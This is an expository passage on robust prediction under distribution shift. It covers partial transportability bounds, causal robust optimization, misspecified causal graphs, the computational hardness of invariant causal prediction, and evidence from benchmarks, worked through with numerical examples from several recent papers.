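The selection diagram and source data may limit a predictor's target risk even when they do not determine the target distribution. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) studies this limit by considering every collection of SCMs, one for each source and one for the target, that reproduces the source distributions and agrees with the selection diagram. A predictor's worst-case risk is its largest target risk over all these collections. This approach partially identifies the target risk for outcomes with finitely many categories, without assuming linearity.

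One of their examples has an outcome $Y$, ten binary causes $C_1,\dots,C_{10}$ and two further binary covariates, $W$ and $Z$. A hidden bit $U$ equals 1 with probability 0.2. The outcome is $U$ plus the ten causes, modulo 2. The covariate $W$ is a noisy copy of $U$. The covariate $Z$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.9 and otherwise equals $W$. Only the mechanisms of the causes and of $W$ may change. Jalaldoust and colleagues report these error rates for three classifiers:

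| Classifier | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of causes and $W$, modulo 2 | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Sum of causes, modulo 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

(The published mechanisms imply slightly different values, such as 2% instead of 4% and 50% instead of 49% in the first row.)

The classifier with $W$ does best on average in the sources because $W$ reveals the hidden bit there, but in the target $W$ is a coin flip. The causal predictor has the same error everywhere. Predicting from $Z$ gives a much lower error in all three environments, even though $Z$ is an effect of $Y$ and depends partly on the unstable $W$.

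These errors are for one chosen target. The diagram also permits a target in which every cause is 0 and $W$ is always the opposite of $U$. Then $W$ is the opposite of $Y$, so the first classifier is always wrong. The classifier $Z$ is wrong whenever it copies $W$, which is 10% of the time, and no permitted target gives it a higher error. Its worst-case error is therefore 10%, half that of the causal predictor.

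### Response types and a linear programme

Finding the worst target in general requires searching through all possible SCMs, where hidden variables can have any distribution and enter the assignments in any way. This search becomes finite-dimensional if the observed variables are discrete. For example, if a binary $X$ affects a binary $Y$, each individual's $Y$ responds to $X$ in one of four ways, whatever the hidden variables are: always 0, always 1, copy $X$, or take the opposite of $X$. The hidden variables matter only through the joint distribution of $X$ and these response types.

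A model written in this form is called a canonical model. For any number of discrete variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues assign each variable $V$ a response variable $r_V$ and solve

$$\max_{\mathcal N^1,\dots,\mathcal N^K,\mathcal N^*} \; \mathbb E_{\mathcal N^*}\big[L(Y,h(X))\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss of classifier $h$, $\mathcal N^1$ to $\mathcal N^K$ are canonical models of the $K$ sources, and $\mathcal N^*$ is a canonical model of the target. There are two kinds of constraint. Each source model must reproduce its source's distribution, and if two environments share the mechanism of $V$, the distribution of $r_V$ must be the same in both. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the maximum is a tight upper bound on the target risk, which means that no smaller number is valid for all models that fit.

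The paper illustrates the method with the "bow" graph, in which $X$ affects $Y$ and a hidden variable affects both. The target shares the mechanism of $Y$ with source 1 and the mechanism of $X$ with source 2. The classifier predicts the opposite of $X$. Calculated from the published mechanisms, its error is 0.095 in source 1 and 0.055 in source 2, and no classifier does better in either source.

Source 1 has the following distribution.

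| | $Y=0$ | $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X=0$ | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| $X=1$ | 0.7225 | 0.0475 |

Source 2 gives a probability of 0.14 that $X=1$ in the target. The unknowns are the shares of individuals with each combination of $X$ and response type. The objective and all constraints are linear in these shares, so the problem is a linear programme. One of its solutions is small enough to check by hand.

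| Response type | Total share | Where it occurs in source 1 | Where it occurs in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.77 | 0.7225 at $X=1$, 0.0475 at $X=0$ | all at $X=0$ |
| Always 1 | 0.1825 | all at $X=0$ | 0.14 at $X=1$, 0.0425 at $X=0$ |
| Copy | 0.0475 | all at $X=1$ | all at $X=0$ |
| Opposite | 0 | – | – |

The response types have the same total shares in source 1 and the target because the two share the mechanism of $Y$, but the hidden variable pairs these types with different values of $X$. The classifier is wrong whenever $Y=X$, so its target error is $0.77+0.14+0.0475=0.9575$.

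No solution has a higher error. In source 1, 0.1825 of the population has $X=0$ and $Y=1$, so these individuals are of type "always 1" or "opposite". In the target, the classifier can be wrong about them only if they have $X=1$, and only 0.14 of the population does, so it is right about at least $0.1825 - 0.14 = 0.0425$ of the population.

Jalaldoust and colleagues report a much lower worst-case error for this classifier, 0.18. Their estimate comes from a gradient-based search with neural networks, and the explicit solution above shows that it is too low for the model as published. Their estimates are also too low in the example with ten causes, where they report worst-case errors of 90% for the classifier with $W$ and 5% for $Z$, compared with the exact values of 100% and 10%. A search that stops too early misses the worst target and can return an error below the true bound, so a safety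 guarantee based on it could understate the risk.

The exact value also changes the conclusion of the bow example, because a bound of 0.96 offers no protection when a coin toss has an error of 0.5 in every environment. This is so even though the analyst knows the whole graph and each mechanism appears in one of the sources. Source 1 shows how $Y$ responds to $X$ only under its own pairing of hidden variables with $X$, and no source has the target's pairing.

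### Scaling up the calculation

Exact programmes grow quickly. The ten binary causes in the example have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations of values, so $Y$ has $2^{1024}$ response types, or about $10^{308}$. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent each mechanism by a neural network, whose parameters are shared between environments that share the mechanism. The source networks must fit the source data, and the target networks are trained to maximise the predictor's risk. With unlimited data and an optimisation that finds the true maximum, this method gives the same tight bound.

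The Neural-TR algorithm also avoids unnecessary searching. It divides the variables into groups connected by hidden common causes. If all of a group's mechanisms are the same in a source and the target, the algorithm estimates that group's part of the target distribution directly from the source. The search covers only the remaining groups.

Coloured MNIST is a convenient case because the target can differ from the sources only in how colour depends on the label, so the source data determine the rest of the target distribution. The worst target gives the images of each label the colour on which the classifier makes the most mistakes. Jalaldoust and colleagues estimate worst-case errors of about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for invariant risk minimization, against 25% for a classifier trained on grey images. The usual test environment, in which the colours are mostly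 but not always reversed, is easier than the worst target.

### Searching for the best predictor

Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), also from Jalaldoust and colleagues, searches for the predictor with the smallest upper bound on risk. Starting from any predictor, it uses Neural-TR to find the target distribution with the highest risk and adds a sample from that distribution to a collection. It then applies group DRO to the collection to choose a new predictor. It repeats these steps until the new worst-case risk is at most a tolerance $\delta$ above the largest risk in the collection.

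Group DRO failed earlier because it was limited to mixtures of the training environments. Here it runs on environments that the algorithm constructs from the graph, and these may be quite unlike the training environments.

The same procedure works with the three-variable model if we know that $X_2$ is an effect and that $s^2\le100$, even if every training record came from the undisturbed model. The search starts from $b=\tfrac12$, for which the worst environment has $s^2=100$ and the risk is 25.5. The best predictor for that environment has $b=1/102$ and a risk of 0.99. The worst environment for this predictor is again $s^2=100$, so the search stops.

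The proof that CRO works is short. Let $h$ be the predictor it returns, $h^*$ the best possible predictor and $\mathcal D$ the collection of constructed distributions. Then

$$R(h)-\delta \;\le\; \max_{D\in\mathcal D}R_D(h) \;\le\; \max_{D\in\mathcal D}R_D(h^*) \;\le\; R(h^*).$$

The first inequality is the stopping rule. The second holds because $h$ minimises the largest risk over the collection, and the third because every distribution in the collection is a possible target. The excess worst-case risk is therefore at most $\delta$, apart from sampling error. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the search ends after finitely many steps if all variables are discrete. However, the first inequality requires Neural-TR to find the true worst case. If it does not, CRO can stop early and return a predictor with a false guarantee.

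On Coloured MNIST, the search took three rounds. The worst target for a random initial classifier had an almost perfect association between colour and label, so the next classifier, trained on a sample from that target, relied on colour. Its worst-case error was close to 100%, on a target with the opposite association. A classifier trained on both samples could no longer benefit from colour and used the shape of the digit, with a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison with ordinary training, group DRO and invariant risk minimization is uneven, because only CRO receives the selection diagram.

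### What a wrong graph costs

All these guarantees assume that the diagram is correct. How much a mistake matters depends on which arrow is wrong. In the table, the first two rows use the model with the additional effect $X_3 := Y + N_3$, and the last two use the three-variable model. Each predictor is chosen using the assumed diagram.

| Mistake in the diagram | Recommended predictor | Promised worst-case risk | Actual risk at shift variance 100 |
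|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ can shift, but its selection arrow is missing | $\tfrac12(X_1+X_3)$ | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| $X_3$ cannot shift, but has a selection arrow | $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ is an effect, but drawn as a cause | $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| $X_2$ is a cause, but drawn as an effect | $X_1$ | 1 | 26 |

(The shift is on $X_3$ in the first row and on $X_2$ in the others.)

An unnecessary selection arrow wastes information, since a risk of 0.5 was attainable in the second row, but the guarantee still holds. An analyst who is unsure whether a covariate's mechanism can change should therefore add the arrow. The direction of the arrow between $X_2$ and $Y$ has no similarly safe choice, because a mistake either way makes the risk grow without limit.

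An analyst can detect some mistakes in the graph from the training data. The chain $X_1\to Y\to X_2$ implies that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $Y$. The rival graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence and fits the data only because its coefficients happen to cancel exactly. If the analyst assumes faithfulness, which excludes such coincidences, and no hidden common causes, they can reject the rival without knowing when $X_2$ was measured.

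A near-coincidence is harder to detect. Suppose the rival is true, but its coefficient on $X_1$ is 0.55 instead of 0.5. In the undisturbed environment, the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ given $Y$ is about $-0.03$. With 1,000 records, its standard error is also about 0.03, so a test would usually fail to detect it. The analyst would accept the chain, choose $X_1$ as the predictor and have a risk of about 26 at $s^2=100$.

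With real data, the correct diagram is usually unknown. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the surgery estimator on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, using a diagram they had drawn themselves. They assumed that the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind speed change between seasons and that unrecorded factors influence both the weather variables and the rentals. In each of two years, they predicted rentals in each season using data from the other three. The surgery estimator had the lowest mean squared error in three of the eight tests. Anchor regression had the lowest in the other five, tying with least squares in one. In the third season of the second year, the surgery estimator's error was 54.8, compared with 46.7 for anchor regression and 47.7 for least squares. An error in the diagram or the linear Gaussian models used to fit each part could explain this, but the results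 do not show which.

### An inaccurate graph in a physical experiment

Kühne and colleagues ran an experiment on a device whose causal graph is partly documented. The device is one of the Causal Chambers, machines that researchers control over the internet to take measurements from a real physical system. It is a tunnel with a coloured light source and a pair of sensors, one infrared and one visible-light, at each of three positions. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the first infrared sensor reads above a threshold. The seven covariates are the red, green and blue settings of the light source and the four readings from the sensors at positions 2 and 3.

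Interventions adjust a small lamp and a polarising filter depending on $Y$, which changes the readings at position 3. Kühne and colleagues trained their predictors on 10,000 records from each of three environments. Two of these environments had an active intervention, which switched the lamp and filter on when $Y=1$. The researchers then defined 49 candidate environments, some of which reversed this pattern. For each predictor, a simulated opponent chose the available environment with the lowest average prediction.

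The device's documentation suggests a graph in which the light source affects each sensor separately. The readings at different positions should then be independent given the light settings. In that graph, the stable blanket of $Y$ contains only the three light settings, because the readings at position 2 would add nothing and those at position 3 are open to intervention. But tests rejected these independences in most of the training environments. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause of all the sensor readings, such as background light. Adding it to the graph brings the two readings at position 2 into the stable blanket.

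They also used stabilized classification, which needs no graph. It tests all 128 subsets of the covariates, keeps those that appear invariant across the training environments and predict well, and averages the resulting classifiers. Only the stable blanket of the graph with the hidden cause passed both tests.

| Predictor uses | Result |
|---|---|
| Light settings (stable blanket of the inaccurate graph) | Stable, but less accurate than predictors that add the readings at position 2 |
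| Light settings and readings at position 2 (selected from the data) | Lowest squared error once the opponent can choose among at least 5 environments |
| All seven covariates | Opponent can lower the average prediction; highest squared error when the choice of environments is large |

The inaccurate graph caused a mild failure. Because it omitted a hidden cause, the analyst ignored useful readings, much as an unnecessary selection arrow would have led them to do, but the predictor remained stable. If the graph had wrongly shown position 3 as safe from intervention, it would have led the analyst to a predictor that the opponent could exploit.

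The data-driven method succeeded partly because the training environments already included interventions on position 3. If those environments had differed only in the light settings, the readings at position 3 could have passed the invariance test, just as $X_2$ does when only $X_1$ shifts in training. Kühne and colleagues warn that invariance across the training environments may not hold after deployment. The opponent was also limited, because it aimed for low predictions rather than high error and, in the reported results, could choose among at most the 24 environments closest to a reference environment. Those 24 did not include the strongest reversals of the training pattern.

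### Using several candidate graphs

An analyst who is unsure of the graph can calculate a predictor's worst-case risk under each plausible graph and take the largest. For the two graphs at the start, with shifts of $X_2$ up to $s^2=100$ and no hidden variables, this gives the earlier compromise, $b=1/4$. If the second graph may also contain a hidden common cause of $X_2$ and $Y$, the whole line of models is possible again, and a finite bound requires a limit on $c$.

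Listing every candidate graph becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Five variables already allow 29,281 graphs without cycles or hidden variables. Jalaldoust and colleagues suggest extending their bounds to partially known graphs, or to classes of graphs that the data cannot tell apart, but leave this to future work. Other methods learn the graph from data before looking for a stable predictor. But a bound computed from a single learned graph does not account for errors in that graph.

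## What do finite samples and real data show?

If a method only minimises the training worst-case risk, more records from the same environments reduce its excess training worst-case risk but do not close the coverage gap. Invariance methods also use the records to select the covariates they rely on, so a small sampling error can lead to a wrong selection and a large coverage gap.

### How a test accepts an unstable set

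Suppose the training environments of the three-variable model have $s^2=0$ and $s^2=0.1$. The set $\{X_1,X_2\}$ is not invariant, because the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.500 in the first environment and 0.476 in the second. An analyst estimates this weight in each environment by least squares and rejects invariance if the two estimates differ significantly at the 5% level. With 1,000 records per environment, the difference has a standard error of 0.022, almost as large as the true difference of 0.024. The test therefore wrongly accepts the set as invariant about 81% of the time.

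| Shift variance in the second environment | Difference in best weights | Chance of accepting $\{X_1,X_2\}$ with 1,000 records | Records per environment for an 80% chance of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 95% | 630,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 81% | 6,900 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 17% | 910 |
| 1 | 0.167 | under 0.1% | 130 |
| 3 | 0.300 | under 0.1% | 36 |

For weak shifts, a shift variance ten times smaller requires nearly a hundred times as many records.

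An analyst who accepts $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and fits the pooled data gets $b\approx0.49$. This predictor's worst-case risk over the training environments is only 0.0003 above the lowest achievable, but its risk at $s^2=100$ is 24.3. More records from the same two environments would help in this case, because the analyst would eventually detect the instability and return to $X_1$.

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) protects against this mistake by keeping only the covariates shared by all accepted sets. An unstable set that passes the test can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, note that the analyst can therefore set the probability that ICP selects only true causes, for example to 95%, but that ICP often selects nothing. In this example it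 selects nothing even with unlimited data, because the empty set is also invariant, so it predicts the mean of $Y$ and has a risk of 2.

### The cost of searching through subsets

ICP tests every subset of the covariates, which means about a million tests for twenty covariates and about $10^{15}$ for fifty. Gu and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

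Their theorem assumes that the analyst knows all the covariances in two environments exactly, so there is no sampling error. The analyst only has to determine whether some set of covariates has the same best linear weights in both environments, with at least one nonzero weight. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is conjectured to be false.

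The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3SAT in the covariances of two environments. The puzzle has $k$ clauses, such as "$v_1$ is true, or $v_2$ is false, or $v_5$ is false", and a solution assigns truth values that satisfy them all. Seven of the eight combinations of truth values for a clause's three variables satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create a covariate for each of these seven combinations in each clause, plus one extra covariate, for a total of $7k+1$. In the first environment, the covariates are uncorrelated and the best weight on each is 1, whichever set of covariates is used. In the second, two covariates have an additional covariance if their combinations contradict each other. The weights stay at 1 only for a set that contains the extra covariate and one covariate from each clause, with no contradictions between their combinations. Such a set exists exactly when the puzzle has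 a solution.

Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to one invariant set, so the problem remains hard even if there is at most one invariant set, although this version of the theorem also requires ruling out fast randomised algorithms. It is also hard to find coefficients whose predictions come close to those of an invariant set. In sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods such as the lasso can still predict reasonably well when they select the wrong covariates.

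These theorems concern the hardest cases, and a fast method can still work under favourable conditions. Gu and colleagues propose one that minimises half the average squared error plus a penalty $\gamma w_j|\beta_j|$ for each covariate. In the simplest version, $w_j$ measures how much the best prediction from covariate $j$ alone varies between environments. Take the three-variable model with $s^2=0$ and $s^2=3$. The best weight on $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments, so $X_1$ has no penalty. The best weight on $X_2$ alone falls from $2/3$ to $1/3$. With standardised covariates, the solution is

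$$b=\frac{1-\gamma/\sqrt2}{3.5}\quad\text{for }\gamma\le\sqrt2,\qquad b=0\quad\text{for larger }\gamma.$$

With $\gamma=0$, the predictor is the least-squares fit to the pooled data, $b=0.29$. Raising $\gamma$ moves it gradually toward the causal predictor, which it reaches at $\gamma=1.41$.

The method examines each covariate once instead of testing every subset. It recovers the causal coefficients if the environments differ enough and the causes are uncorrelated in every environment. If two causes are correlated and an intervention changes their correlation, the best weight for each cause when used alone can change, and the method then penalises true causes. More general versions examine each covariate together with several others, which weakens the assumption but requires more computation.

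### A few labelled records from the target

So far the analyst has had no outcomes from the environment where the predictor will be used. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies what changes when a few are available. The learner has many records from a source distribution, $n$ labelled records from one target distribution, and a list of candidate covariate sets, which may come from a causal graph or from invariance tests. It fits a linear predictor to the source data for each set, then uses the target records to choose among these predictors or average them. The goal is low risk in this target, which may require a different predictor than low worst-case risk does.

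The difficulty depends on the margin $\Delta$, the difference in target risk between a candidate and the best candidate. In the four-variable model, $X_3:=Y+N_3$ is an effect that no intervention can change. Suppose the source is undisturbed and the target shifts $X_2$ by a constant $t$. Least squares on all the source covariates gives $\tfrac13(X_1+X_2+X_3)$, with a target risk of $\tfrac13+t^2/9$. Least squares on the stable blanket gives $\tfrac12(X_1+X_3)$, with a risk of $\tfrac12$.

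| Squared shift $t^2$ | Risk using all covariates | Risk using the stable blanket | Margin $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 0.50 | 10.9 |

Kostin and colleagues prove that a number of target records proportional to $1/\Delta$ is enough to do as well as the better of two candidates, provided that source data are plentiful and the better one is close to the best linear predictor for the target. The number of target records must also exceed a minimum that depends on the number of covariates but not on $\Delta$. With fewer than a constant multiple of $1/\Delta$ target records, every algorithm has an excess risk of at least $\Delta/8$ with non-negligible probability for some pair of source and target, even with unlimited source data. The candidates are therefore hardest to tell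 apart when their risks are almost equal, as they are near $t^2=1.5$ in the table, but choosing the wrong one then adds little risk.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target records has a weaker general guarantee, which requires about $1/\Delta^2$ records. For $\Delta=0.1$ this is 100 records instead of 10, ignoring constants. The algorithm with the better rate first discards candidates whose predictions are too far from those of a model fitted to the target records alone. It then averages the remaining candidates, discards any that are far from the average, and repeats. If no candidate survives the first step, it returns the target-only model.

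Kostin and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation that adds a second cause to the four-variable model. The two source environments differed only in the first cause, so every set containing that cause passed the invariance test. ICP kept only the first cause, and its risk grew without limit as the second cause shifted further in the target. Invariant risk minimization, risk extrapolation and group DRO all gave the same predictor as ordinary training, and that predictor failed when the unstable effect shifted. Under moderate shifts, the new algorithm could not reliably eliminate the unstable candidates with four target records, and it did worse than the stable blanket. With eight records, its excess risk was much smaller. Under strong shifts, four records were enough even when the candidate list contained all 16 subsets of the covariates.

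The researchers also used the light tunnel from the Causal Chambers, with 10,000 records from each of three source environments and an unseen intervention as the target. Averaged over 50 runs, ordinary training on the source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and ICP. The new algorithm had a low error with few target records, and with more target records it did better than choosing the best candidate. The researchers set its two tuning constants by a rule of thumb, which does not guarantee that they satisfy the theorem's conditions.

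In a further experiment on gene activity, ICP's invariance test rejected every subset of the nine genes used as covariates. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to the many unobserved genes and possibly to nonlinear relationships. Because the test had not narrowed the search, the algorithm had to start from all 512 subsets.

### When some causes are unobserved

Zuo and Wang (2026) argue in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that unobserved causes help explain why causal predictors underperform on real data, because an intervention on an unobserved cause can change the distribution of $Y$ given the observed causes.

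In the three-variable model, let $N_Y$ be a hidden cause of $Y$ that interventions can change. In terms of the observed variables, this is the forbidden arrow $E\to Y$. The covariate $X_2$ is now a proxy for $N_Y$.

| Change in the new environment | Risk of $X_1$ | Risk of $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.50 |
| hidden cause moves by 3 | 10 | 2.75 |
| variance of hidden cause rises by 100 | 101 | 25.5 |
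| shift of variance 100 on $X_2$ | 1 | 25.5 |

The causal predictor is better only in the last row. Its risk is no longer constant, and discarding the proxy makes the predictor more vulnerable to changes in the hidden cause.

Zuo and Wang propose EACS, a method that decides separately in each environment whether to use such proxies. It fits a predictor for each subset of covariates on the pooled training data, then learns a rule for choosing among the subsets. The rule uses only summaries of the covariates, such as their variances and correlations, so it needs no outcomes from the new environment. If only the noise in $X_2$ can change, the variance of $X_2-X_1$ is $2+s^2$, and the analyst should use $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ when this variance is below 4 and $X_1$ alone when it is above 4.

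But the last two rows of the table have the same covariate distribution if all the noises are Gaussian, even though the proxy is valuable in one and harmful in the other. Zuo and Wang show that no rule based on unlabelled covariates can choose correctly in both cases. Labelled target records would distinguish them.

### Bicycle rentals and incomes

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on the bicycle records that Subbaswamy and colleagues had used, but treated each of 730 days as an environment. The covariates were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The researchers divided the days into five consecutive blocks and predicted each block with models trained on the other four.

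In a second test, they predicted the logarithm of individual income from 2018 US census data. The 51 environments were states and territories, with an average of about 32,600 people each, and there were 590 covariate columns. They again held out one-fifth of the environments at a time. The table gives the mean squared error over all held-out environments.

| Method | Bicycle rentals | Log income |
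|---|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Lasso | 35.09 | 0.6168 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| ICP | 47.44 | not run |

(The contextual predictor lets every coefficient vary with the summary of the new environment's covariates.)

ICP selected no covariates in any of the five bicycle tests, so it predicted the same value for every hour. Zuo and Wang left ICP out of the income tests because searching all subsets of covariates was infeasible. Anchor regression selected $\gamma=1$ in every bicycle test, so it reduced to ordinary least squares. In the income data, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between test blocks.

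Most of these numbers are averages over environments, so they give little information about the worst case. For example, when the contextual predictor used a simpler, fixed summary of the covariates, its mean error on the income data rose from 0.61 to 1.18. Most of the increase came from Alaska, where its error was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares and 0.89 for EACS. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states, so the predictor had to extrapolate its coefficients.

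### What benchmarks measure

Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors that use only causal covariates with predictors that use all covariates on tabular tasks. Zuo and Wang cite their work for the finding that causal predictors often do no better than ordinary training, even when the test environments differ substantially from the training ones. The older DomainBed benchmark (2021) became a standard reference for the same problem with learned representations. Kostin and colleagues cite both in reporting that ordinary training frequently outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the training environments often do not identify the invariant set, and because an invariant set may predict poorly in a particular target environment.

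Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) offer a further explanation. According to Zuo and Wang's summary, they argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts preserve the spurious correlations it relies on. Ordinary training can perform best on such benchmarks without contradicting the minimax theory.

For example, suppose that $s^2$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the three-variable model, in both the training and the held-out environments. Ordinary training gives a predictor with $b=0.4$, whose risk is between 0.52 and 0.68 in every held-out environment. The causal predictor does worse, with a risk of 1 in all of them. The minimax theory predicts this result, since the causal predictor has the lower risk only when $s^2$ exceeds 3.

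Adding a reversed environment need not change the ranking by average risk either. If $X_2:=-Y+N_2$, the predictor with $b=0.4$ has a risk of 2.76. With one such environment among 20, its average risk is only 0.71. More than 18% of the environments would have to be reversed before the causal predictor had the lower average. To test a worst-case claim, a benchmark therefore needs to include damaging shifts and report the risk in the worst environment separately. The result still covers only the environments included in the benchmark.

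The choice of measure can affect which method looks best. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its method was competitive with others in average accuracy across domains but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain. The paper also calls for more real-world benchmarks that exhibit worst-case behaviour.

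A causal method may perform poorly because the shifts were mild, but also because it chose the wrong covariates or because its causal assumptions were false. In the bicycle data, ICP failed because it found no invariant covariates, and stronger test shifts would not have changed that. The causal predictor can also lose under strong shifts if hidden causes shift, as in the second and third rows of the table above.

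### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Another reading of the benchmarks is that damaging shifts are rare and guarding against them is a waste. Gu and colleagues illustrate how guarding against shifts can reduce accuracy, using a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. In one training environment, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. In the other, both figures are 70%. An invariant classifier ignores the background because its relationship with the animal changes between environments. This is the best choice if a new environment reverses the relationship completely, but a classifier that also uses the background may be more accurate wherever the figures are above 50%, and both training environments are well above that.

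Ordinary training has a lower average risk than the causal predictor only if damaging shifts are rare enough, and larger shifts must be rarer. In the example with $b=0.4$, ordinary training has an average risk of 0.6 in normal environments and a risk of 16.5 at $s^2=100$, so it does better on average if such shifts occur in fewer than about 2.5% of environments. For shifts with $s^2=10{,}000$, the threshold is about 0.025%, or one environment in 4,000. Justifying a decision to ignore the worst case therefore requires assumptions about both the probability and the size of future shifts, and a benchmark with a few dozen environments cannot establish that a shift is that rare.

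The average is the right measure if gains in one environment can offset losses in another, as they may for an insurer with customers in many regions. Patients at a hospital where a diagnostic model fails gain nothing from the model's accuracy elsewhere, so they have more reason to care about the worst case. But even they have no reason to accept less accurate diagnoses to protect against a shift that cannot happen at their hospital.

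Benchmarks such as Coloured MNIST can show whether a method withstands a reversed correlation, but not how often reversals happen, because their designers built the reversal in. Zuo and Wang also cite Bell and colleagues (2024), who found that the best methods often differ between benchmarks for spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues suggest relying on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand, but an analyst can identify it only with some idea of which shifts to expect.
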